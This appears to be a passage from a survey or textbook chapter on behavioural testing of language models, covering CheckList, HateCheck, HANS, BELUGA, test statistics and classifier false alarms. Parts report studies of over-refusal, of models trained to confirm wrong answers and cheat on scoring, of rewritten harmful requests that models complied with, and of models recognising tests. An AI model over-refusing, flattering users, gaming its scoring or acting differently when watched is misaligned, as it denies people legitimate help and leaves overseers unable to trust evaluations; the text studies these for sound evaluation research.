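Later test suites applied CheckList's method to narrower problems. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, which tests hate speech detectors. They chose its functionalities from earlier research and from interviews with people at organisations that deal with online hate. Some functionalities cover hateful statements, such as threats or slurs, and others cover harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an abusive remark to condemn it. A detector that flags every text with an offensive word would pass many tests of the first kind but fail many of the second. Bhatt and colleagues' tests had no such harmless examples.

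XSTest uses the same idea to find chatbots that refuse too much. It pairs safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, with questions that a model should refuse. A chatbot that refused everything would look perfectly safe on a suite that contained only the unsafe questions.

HateCheck and XSTest use test categories chosen in advance. Ribeiro and Lundberg's AdaTest leaves more of that choice to a language model. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) goes further and derives its categories from the failures. Saban took 2,664 tasks from six existing benchmarks, recorded which of 18 models passed each one, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. A program then grouped these mainly by which models had failed them, giving only a little weight to their wording. GPT-5.4 named the groups.

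This produced 25 groups, and 87% of them combined tasks from more than one benchmark. Some mathematics problems, for example, were grouped with science questions because the same models failed both. To test whether the groups were useful, Saban rebuilt them without one model and used a small sample of tasks to rank that model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated ranking correlated with the true one at 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 tasks chosen at random. With 500 tasks, using the groups was barely better than random choice, and three other ways of choosing tasks did better.

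The method saves effort, but its groups are harder to interpret than CheckList's capabilities. The same models can fail two tasks for unrelated reasons, and the name GPT-5.4 later gives a group is only a guess at what its tasks share. Saban also classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. That is surprisingly many for benchmarks on which leading models usually score highly, so some of the failures may come from wrong answer keys or faulty scoring. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, so Saban filled the gaps with each model's average.

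### Old cues and new language models

Current language models usually answer inference questions without any fine-tuning on MNLI, so they have had less opportunity to learn its cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether eight of them, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, could still benefit from those cues. They deleted all the nouns from MNLI's sentences, which leaves many pairs that a person would struggle to label, and measured how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

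R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (full score − chance).

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI for comparison, scored 87.8% on whole sentences and kept 72% of its above-chance performance when the nouns were removed (R = 72). Since chance is 33.3%, it still answered about 73% of items correctly. The seven language models that answered without a separate reasoning stage kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI. On ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, the same seven kept only 14–29%. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

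The models might have done well on damaged MNLI sentences because they had seen the originals during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for the premises in a public text collection very similar to two of the models' pretraining data. Premises found there gave no consistent advantage. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions.

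They then had two other language models write new examples based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Some examples followed MNLI's instructions and style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across models.

| | 168 examples in MNLI's style | 148 examples without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
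| R with nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs left | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its performance on the examples in MNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the other examples. No model could have seen any of these sentences before, so the pattern suggests that the models relied on cues rather than memory. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the longer hypotheses in the set without cues, and in most cases only one volunteer checked each example.

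The first row of the table shows that all eight models were right at least 93% of the time when given whole sentences without familiar cues. BERT failed on HANS because it used a shortcut and often had no better method available. These newer models can evidently draw simple inferences without the cues. They also benefit from cues when part of the sentence is missing, so a high score on MNLI does not show whether they are drawing inferences or using cues.

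### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested how consistently the newest models answer simple questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The questions include counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and listing the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. More than half of the questions come with an image.

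Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The score for a family is the product over its four questions, so it estimates the chance of 16 right answers in 16 tries. A model with a single mistake in a family's 24 answers is right 96% of the time, but scores only 33% on that family.

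| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

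The top five models got 96–98% of questions right on one try, but averaged 86% on the family score. Some drop is inevitable when a model has 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, its family score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored much higher because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

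This resembles CheckList's invariance tests, which check that a model's answer stays the same after a change that should not matter. Asking the same question again is the smallest such change. But an invariance test compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass. Kelly and colleagues compare each answer with the correct one, which can differ between variants, for example when a new picture shows a different number of mugs. In that respect, the family score is more like consistency on a contrast set.

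As with CheckList's published failure rates, the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had got it wrong at least once. Of the 18 models they report on, 16 came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. Individual people working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on one try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

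Most of the remaining mistakes came from misreading pictures, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers by another AI model's classification. The top nine models scored 83–97% on text-only families and 64–89% on families with images. More time to reason helped mainly with text and symbols. Between its low and high reasoning settings, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

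Some of the mistakes look like those the older shortcuts caused. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise in the question. A BERT model that matched words and ignored their order made a similar mistake, though the newer models make it far less often on questions this simple.

The variants also revealed problems that a single question would have missed. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of the four questions, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions were wrong, so a suite with only those three would have put the failure rate at about 3%.

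## What happens when models are trained on the tests

A developer who finds that a model misreads negation can add negated sentences to its training data. Bhatt and colleagues repaired Microsoft's offensive-content detector this way, and the gain was much larger on the templates used in training than on templates written by other people. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe the choice as a dilemma. Not acting on a suite's findings wastes them, but a model trained on similar examples may learn patterns specific to the suite. Its pass rate will then overstate its ability, just as a held-out score can.

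### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

McCoy and colleagues found that all four of their models failed on HANS. They then generated another 30,000 pairs of the same 30 types, none of which appeared in HANS, and added them to MNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for DA, which ignores word order and so cannot tell some of the pairs apart. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4% for BERT and from 77.3% to 77.6% for ESIM, but fell from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN and from 72.4% to 66.0% for DA.

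The models could have done this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training without some of the sentence types and tested the models on those. BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb, where "certainly" implies that the rest of the sentence is true and "probably" does not. But it got every withheld passive wrong when the hypothesis followed from the premise, as with "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". Before the extra training, it had been right on 95% of the word-overlap pairs in which the hypothesis followed. The training data still contained passives whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive, apparently replacing one shortcut with another.

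Some of the learning carried over to unfamiliar sentences. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another team's word-overlap examples, which use comparisons such as one animal being nastier than another. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. The extra training improved BERT's performance greatly on the short examples and modestly on the long ones.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

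In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) set out to diagnose why a challenge set is hard. They took a model that did well on its ordinary test set but badly on the challenge set, fine-tuned it on a few challenge examples, and measured its scores on both sets again.

If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably had too few examples of that kind. If neither score moves, the model itself seems to have a weakness that training on such examples does not fix. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different proportions of each label or because one contains an artefact that the other lacks.

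Liu and colleagues tried this on five challenge sets for language inference and on Jia and Liang's passages with an added distractor, using two models for each task.

| Challenge set | What is different | Gap between the two scores | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Closes | Holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Closes | Holds |
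| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Remains | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Remains | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | Claims about quantities | Closes | Falls |
| Distractors in SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% closes | Falls |

With only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation and the whole gap on numerical reasoning. But no model learns arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the numerical reasoning set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The distractors had a similar flaw, because they always came last. A model could learn to ignore the end of every passage, and it would then do worse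 on ordinary passages with the answer there.

The same suspicion applies to the two sets on which inoculation worked best. Every negation example ends with the same five words, which never affect the label. A model can learn to ignore that phrase without learning anything about negation in general. Closing the gap therefore shows that the model can learn to pass the test, but not that it has acquired the skill. Liu and colleagues also point out that the method is uninformative when most challenge examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label.

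*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) repeated the procedure with the larger RoBERTa, on a task where the model judges claims about a table. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its score on altered examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

### Holding out parts of HateCheck

Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of example, so they could not measure how well the learning transferred to other kinds. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) measured this transfer in *Checking HATECHECK*, using HateCheck, the suite for hate speech detectors. Its 3,728 cases test 29 functionalities. These are grouped into 11 classes, such as negation or misspelling, which correspond to CheckList's capabilities. The hateful cases target seven groups of people.

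They fine-tuned BERT on one of two collections of labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck. In one version, that part was a random half of the suite. In the others, they left out each of the 29 functionalities, 7 target groups or 11 classes of functionality in turn, and tested the model on the cases left out.

When BERT was trained on a random half of the suite, its accuracy on the remaining cases rose greatly, as expected from another i.i.d. split. Accuracy also rose on functionalities and target groups left out of training. It rose more for the groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for each group and changes only the name. When a whole class of functionalities was left out, accuracy on that class fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. For example, training on some negation tests helped BERT with other negation tests, but training on tests of other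 skills did not.

BERT's scores on ordinary tweets fell on both collections after it was trained on HateCheck, and one tweet suggests why. Its writer politely asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. BERT gave a 98% probability that the tweet was harmless before the training and 1% afterwards. HateCheck includes misspelled and spaced-out hate speech but no harmless text written that way, so the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. But its probability that an abusive tweet about men was hateful rose, correctly, from 21% to 98%, although men are not among the seven groups HateCheck covers.

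### BELUGA

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended this design to CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, and called the method BELUGA. Their baseline was BERT fine-tuned only on each task's benchmark. They compared it with three ways of adding cases from the suite: training on the benchmark and then the suite alone, on a mixture of the two from the start, or on the benchmark and then the mixture.

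They again held out each functionality in turn, then each class, and then each of the three test types (MFT, INV and DIR). Every functionality thus received a pass rate from a model that had not trained on it. They averaged these pass rates into a suite score s_T and combined it with the benchmark score s_iid in a harmonic mean:

G = 2 × s_T × s_iid / (s_T + s_iid).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a model cannot make up for a very low benchmark score by passing the tests. The table gives results for models trained without any special techniques. The baseline was never trained on the suite, so it has the same G throughout.

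| Task | Training | Benchmark score | G, seen functionalities | G, unseen functionalities | G, unseen classes | G, unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Benchmark only | 91.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| | Then suite alone | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 66.0 |
| | Then mixture | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | Benchmark only | 91.3 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
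| | Then suite alone | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| | Then mixture | 91.8 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | Benchmark only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| | Then suite alone | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| | Then mixture | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The worst result was in reading comprehension. When BERT was trained on the suite alone, its exact-match score on SQuAD fell from 84.58 to 3.82, although it answered the suite's labelled tests almost perfectly. Its average pass rate on the kinds of test it had trained on, calculated from G, was about 90%, up from 56%. G is 7.3, whereas a simple average of 90 and 3.82 would be about 47, which might make the model look only mediocre.

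Mixing in ordinary examples restored nearly all of the SQuAD score, to 83.41, or to 85.45 when the mixture was used from the start. It helped much less on unfamiliar kinds of tests. When BERT trained on the benchmark and then on the mixture, its pass rates, inferred from the G scores, were 97% on functionalities it had trained on, 58% on functionalities it had not, and 51% on unseen classes. The baseline passed 56% without seeing any tests. A developer who tested only the functionalities used in training would have reported a gain of 41 points, almost none of which carried over to other functionalities.

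Results for sentiment analysis were more encouraging. The corresponding pass rates were 97%, 89% and 72%, against a baseline of 61%, so training on some capabilities did improve others. In duplicate-question detection, by contrast, most of the gain disappeared on unseen functionalities and nearly all of it on unseen classes.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques meant to help models generalise, such as randomly switching off more of the network during training. None was best on every task and measure. The highest average G was 79.2, barely above the 78.8 from simply training on the benchmark and then on the mixture. The baseline averaged 71.7. They nevertheless advise against training on behavioural tests for now.

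A developer using a large language model can instead put the suite's rules in the prompt. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) reports that this helped the largest models most consistently. It also reports that including the rules does not guarantee that a model will follow them, and that performance may have deteriorated on phenomena the suites do not cover.

Newer models also lose general abilities when they train on narrow data. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chat models on short questions and answers that contained new facts. Scores on five general benchmarks fell by 28.1 points on average, largely because the models had learned to answer everything briefly. On an instruction-following test, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20. Shi and colleagues then added an equal number of general instructions, paired with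 the original model's own answers, and trained the model to stay close to those answers. This reduced the average drop to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. The remedy resembles BELUGA's mixture, although these models were trained on facts rather than tests.

### How a constant answer passes every invariance test

An invariance test compares a model's answers only with each other, so a model that labels every text negative always passes. It also passes directional tests that check only that the prediction doesn't move in one particular direction, such as the one that adds an insult to a tweet.

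BELUGA's training on invariance tests leaves the same loophole open. For an original text with predicted probabilities ŷ₀ and an altered copy with probabilities ŷᵢ, training reduces the penalty

ℓ = −Σ_k ŷ₀[k] × log ŷᵢ[k],

where k runs over the labels. If the model gives each of two labels a probability of 50% both times, the penalty is 0.69. If it gives "negative" 99% both times, the penalty is 0.06. The penalty is lowest when the two predictions are identical and certain, and the correct label does not enter into it.

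Luz de Araujo and Roth saw the effect when they withheld all the MFTs and used only INV and DIR cases in the second stage of the sentiment model's training. The model then labelled 95.18% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, when only 47.25% were. Even if all its positive labels were correct, its accuracy was at most about 52%. On the suite's MFT sentences, it labelled only 0.29% negative, when 43.42% were. The model had learned to give one answer for film reviews and the opposite answer for the suite's invented sentences. A model that does this still passes INV tests, because each test compares two texts of the same kind.

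The suite for duplicate questions mostly avoided this problem because its DIR tests specify the correct label, so a model that always gives the same answer fails many of them. The model trained without MFTs called 58.70% of ordinary question pairs non-duplicates, close to the true share of 63.25%.

Constant answers also help to explain why performance on SQuAD collapsed even though the model had labelled tests to learn from. Some of the reading models answered both invariance tests and ordinary SQuAD questions with the first word, a full stop or nothing at all. The suite's invariance tests are altered SQuAD questions, while its MFTs use short invented passages, so a model could learn to read the invented passages properly and give an empty answer to anything that looked like SQuAD.

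Training for invariance can also reinforce a model's existing fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied language models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Two of their methods teach a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. One group of models had been trained on examples of confirming users' correct arithmetic and had started confirming wrong answers too. After the consistency training, they confirmed wrong answers more often, by 10.0 points with one method and 18.8 with the other, although only the larger increase was clearly more than chance.

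According to Africa and Mani, the models' answers to prompts without the cue often had the same fault, so training reproduced it. Earlier studies had better results because they started with models that mostly answered such prompts well. In models trained to cheat on how their work was scored, both methods reduced the cheating by about 50 points. Neither reliably affected models that had learned a spurious correlation from restaurant reviews, the case closest to the shortcuts in benchmarks.

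### Similar templates with opposite labels

Labelled tests can mislead a model too. In CheckList's suite for duplicate questions, one functionality covers relations that work both ways, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates. Another covers relations that don't, so "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not duplicates. The templates are nearly identical apart from the relation.

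If a model trains on only one of these functionalities, every pair it sees with swapped names has the same label. It can learn that swapped names mean "duplicate" (or "not duplicate", depending on the functionality) without using the relation. It will then get the other functionality entirely wrong, much as BERT did with the withheld passives from HANS. The model did better on these questions when Luz de Araujo and Roth held out the whole class, so training on one of the two functionalities was worse than training on neither.

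### Training on generated problems in 2026

According to *Frontier Learning* (2026), developers increasingly use procedurally generated problems in the later stages of training language models. A program creates and checks these problems by rule. It can produce endless new ones, so a model cannot simply memorise the test, but the model can still learn patterns in how the program constructs them.

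Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, showed this with CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which had scored 52–64% beforehand. All four scored over 80% after 2,000 training questions and over 94% after 16,000. The largest model learned no faster than the smallest, which suggests that they learned something simple.

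Many of the questions describe a network of causes, give several probabilities, and ask whether an action would make some outcome more likely. One can nearly always answer correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This is a shortcut because a sound answer depends on the network. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the text.

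Clarke and colleagues suspect that leading commercial models have learned such patterns from published CLadder questions. When they deleted the description of the causal network and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, leading models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so some of CLadder's surface patterns evidently work there too, and the leading models were not using those. The evidence from the fine-tuning experiment is therefore much firmer than the evidence for the explanation of the commercial models' scores.

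Generated problems can teach something more general if they are varied enough. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for solving such problems. The rewards rose faster when each problem was of a single type, but the model made more lasting gains on other benchmarks when several types were combined into one longer problem. Fast progress in training was therefore a poor sign of how much the model would improve elsewhere.

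AI agents can also make errors on kinds of example missing from their training data. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 3,000 generated purchasing scenarios to decide which planned actions to withdraw when, for instance, someone revokes a budget. On new families of scenarios, its decisions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 54% before this training. But it wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid backup justification. The prompt explained, with an example, that such actions should go ahead, but the training scenarios contained no backup justifications.

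Abouzahra then added scenarios with backups, along with other changes, and trained three more models. These models made this mistake at most once in 34 cases. They were better at withdrawing actions whose authority depended on a cancelled permission (26 to 41 of 55, up from 13), but worse at keeping actions with independent authority (6 to 9 of 18, down from 12). They may have become more likely to withdraw actions in general.

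Another rule, which forbids certain combinations of actions, was missing from both sets of training scenarios. The trained models applied it correctly in 0 to 3 of 19 cases. The original model did so in 5, and two larger models without this training did so in 13 and 14. Abouzahra trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The proposed remedy is to train on matched cases that need opposite treatment, such as a failed justification that has a backup and one that doesn't.

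## What a pass or a failure can show

A test result describes how a model handled particular texts, but developers usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the model understands negation or treats social groups equally. Such conclusions can be wrong because a model may pass when no test covers its fault, or fail when a test expects the wrong answer.

### Behaviours that nobody tests

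CheckList's suite for sentiment analysis checks that changing a person's name does not change the prediction. For example, "I do not like Mary's favourite movie" should get the same label if "Maria" replaces "Mary". Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the suite has no such test for the names of organisations, although one would be equally valid. A model could therefore pass every name test in the suite and still label a complaint differently depending on which company it mentions. In BELUGA, models often did much worse on functionalities left out of their training, which suggests that such gaps matter in practice.

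Ribeiro and colleagues warned that passing their fairness tests does not show that a model is fair. The same limit applies to tests of every other capability.

Testers of ordinary software can use a tool to find which branches of the code, or alternative paths through it, no test has run. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that this measure has limited value for language models, because different prompts don't correspond to different branches of code. They suggest grouping prompts by meaning and checking that every group contains some tests. But this would reveal the gap in CheckList's suite only if the groups were fine enough to separate organisations from people.

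Testers can also measure coverage against what a developer says about its model. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, using a method called LEST. They found 56 claims about safety in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and safety testing. An outsider could test 29 of these claims by sending prompts and reading the answers. Most of the others concerned the model's internals or tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

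Moshood and colleagues then tried to test the 29 claims with 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The requests came from the same three subject areas as the claims, but only 17 claims had any relevant requests. Good results on this benchmark would therefore have been no evidence for the other 12. When a claim passed a relevant test, they recorded it as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified.

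### What zero failures in 300 cases rule out

Suppose a model passes all n cases of a test. If it fails each case independently with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A model that passes all 300 cases in a test could plausibly still fail on up to about 1% of similar cases. With 3,000 cases, that limit falls to about 0.1%. A perfect result on 300 cases is therefore fairly weak assurance for a service that reads a million messages a day, since a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 daily errors.

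The limit also applies only to cases from the same source as the 300. If a developer fills one template at random 300 times, a perfect result limits the failure rate on other fillings of that template. It provides almost no evidence about other ways of expressing a negation, because all 300 sentences share one wording. In the airline example, the model failed 4% of the sentences with "didn't" and 92% of those with "can't say I", so 300 passes with "didn't" would not have revealed the failures with "can't say I".

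Using several templates helps, but 300 cases from ten templates are still worth fewer than 300 independent ones. If k templates have m fillings each, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, the effective number of cases is approximately

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

When ρ is 0, cases from one template are no more alike than any others, and when it is 1, they all pass or all fail together. The table gives the approximate 95% limit on the failure rate after 300 passes.

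| Templates × fillings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 30 × 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 × 30 | 1% | 14% | 26% |
| 1 × 300 | 1% | 78% | 95% |

The tester cannot estimate ρ from a perfect result, so they have to assume a value or estimate one from another model's failures. Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because they treat the templates as a random sample of the ways people express negation, when they are only the ones the tester thought of.

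Kelly and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions come in families of four. To estimate the uncertainty of each score, they resampled the results many times, drawing whole families instead of single questions. This is sensible for models that make some mistakes, but it would not work for a model with a perfect score, because every resample would also be perfect and the margin of error would be zero.

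Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model fails a prompt on one try in five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and would need 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### When the expected answer is wrong

One of CheckList's tests for detecting duplicate questions covers relations in which order matters. For example, "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" are different questions. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released suite labelled all such pairs as duplicates. They took this for an oversight and reversed the labels. With the original labels, a model that answered every pair correctly would have had a failure rate of 100% on this test.

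The error may explain an odd result in the CheckList paper. RoBERTa's answers to active and passive questions fit a rule that two questions are duplicates if the names appear in the same order. Yet the model also seemed to label "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates.

If the published rate came from the wrongly labelled pairs, however, RoBERTa was right to call those two questions different. The rule would then fit these answers too, and would also explain why RoBERTa failed every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which are duplicates. This is an inference from the published rates, and the paper prints the correct expectation for the test. Anyone could check the inference against the stored predictions.

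Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that some of CheckList's Directional Expectation tests (DIRs) for sentiment treat a model's confidence as a measure of how strong the sentiment is. In one test, putting "I used to think" in front of an opinion should not make the model more confident of its original label. In others, adding a word like "really" should not make it less confident, and adding "a little" should not make it more confident. But a model can be almost certain that "The food was fairly good" is mildly positive, and it can be unsure about a strongly worded text because the text is ambiguous.

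Such tests are also hard to fail. BERT's average confidence on the sentiment suite was 0.97. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, at least 70% of its predictions had confidence above 0.9, which could not rise by more than CheckList's tolerance of 0.1. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest testing the strength of sentiment only with models that predict it directly, such as on a scale of one to five stars.

Classifiers choose from a few labels, so testers can state the expected answer exactly. Ma and colleagues note that a question to a chatbot may have many acceptable answers, which makes exact comparison unreliable. Testers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model also makes mistakes.

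### 312 alarms and 19 failures

Moshood and colleagues measured how misleading automatic judgements can be. They tested two models, which had refused 94 and 93 of the 97 original requests. They then sent each model 1,836 rewritten versions, and three automatic classifiers voted on whether it had refused or complied. In 312 cases, the classifiers reported that a model had refused the original but complied with a rewritten version.

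Three researchers examined each of these cases. They judged that 159 of the rewritten requests no longer had the harmful purpose of the original, so answering them was not a failure. In another 94, the model had not really complied. Only 19 cases, or 6%, were clear failures, in which the request was still harmful and the model complied. The researchers could not settle the remaining 40. Even if all 40 were real failures, the total would be 59, less than a fifth of the cases.

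Most of the alarms were false, but repeating the tests would not have exposed this. When Moshood and colleagues ran the 312 prompts four more times, the classifiers again reported compliance about 80% of the time.

The main reason is that real failures were rare. Suppose a model truly fails 10 of 1,000 cases, and the test raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990. The tester sees about 60 failures, but only 10 are real. If the model truly failed 200 cases, the same test would raise about 40 false alarms, and 83% of the failures would be real. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent failures will therefore come from faults in the tests. The figures from LEST fit this explanation. In a sample of 150 rewritten requests, 89% had kept their harmful purpose, but only 28% of the requests behind the 312 alarms clearly had.

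The 19 real failures still contradicted six of the nine claims that Moshood and colleagues could test by looking for refusals, even though both models had refused more than 95% of the original requests. The count may also be too low, because nobody checked the cases that the classifiers had passed. The researchers agreed with one another only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

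Before publishing their questions, Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 families that people could solve reliably and discarded 115, for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and variants that had changed the task. Their selection method probably contributed to these faults, because they had kept only questions that some model got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. After the audit, they had another AI model review the remaining answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them to be possibly right.

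Faults of this kind matter less for most of CheckList's 2020 results. A few bad cases cannot explain why a model fails 90% of a test, although a wrong label applied to a whole template can, as the questions about faithfulness show.

### Failing a test without lacking the skill

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may misread a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. A machine may fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but superficial constraints keep it from showing it. A fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints.

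A model can fail a test because its output is constrained, not because it lacks competence. BERT, for example, had no neutral label in CheckList's sentiment tests. People can also perform below their competence. Crowdworkers made mistakes on HANS, but those mistakes don't show that they didn't understand English.

Kelly and colleagues tried to equalise the conditions by barring both people and AI models from using tools such as calculators and search engines. On the 315 original questions given to people, individuals were right 80% of the time, and half of the questions took them a minute and a half or less. People evidently made many slips on questions meant to be easy.

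The wording of a prompt can be a constraint too. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in two styles. One resembled an exam, with marking criteria and requests to show the working, and the other resembled a request at work that asked only for the answer. The exam style made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, and the model less often gave the bare answer that some programs require. Its accuracy improved only slightly or inconsistently. In code repair, the exam style improved the formatting but not the repairs.

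A scoring program that accepts only a bare number would mark a correct arithmetic answer wrong if the model added an explanation. Before claiming that the model hasn't learned the arithmetic, a tester should score the number and the format separately and ask the question in several ways. But the extra words are a real problem for a company whose software breaks on them, and a decision about using the model depends more on how it performs under realistic conditions than on whether it can do the arithmetic.

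A pass can also mislead if the model got the right answers by a shortcut. For both passes and failures, the remedy is to vary the test conditions and see what the result depends on.

### Models that can recognise a test

People who rely on held-out tests or behavioural suites assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is less safe for models that can detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model could be more careful in tests than elsewhere, or less careful because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

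A model can treat test inputs differently without recognising them as tests. BELUGA's sentiment model did this when it gave film reviews one label and the suite's invented sentences the other. Current language models can also reason about why someone might have written a prompt.

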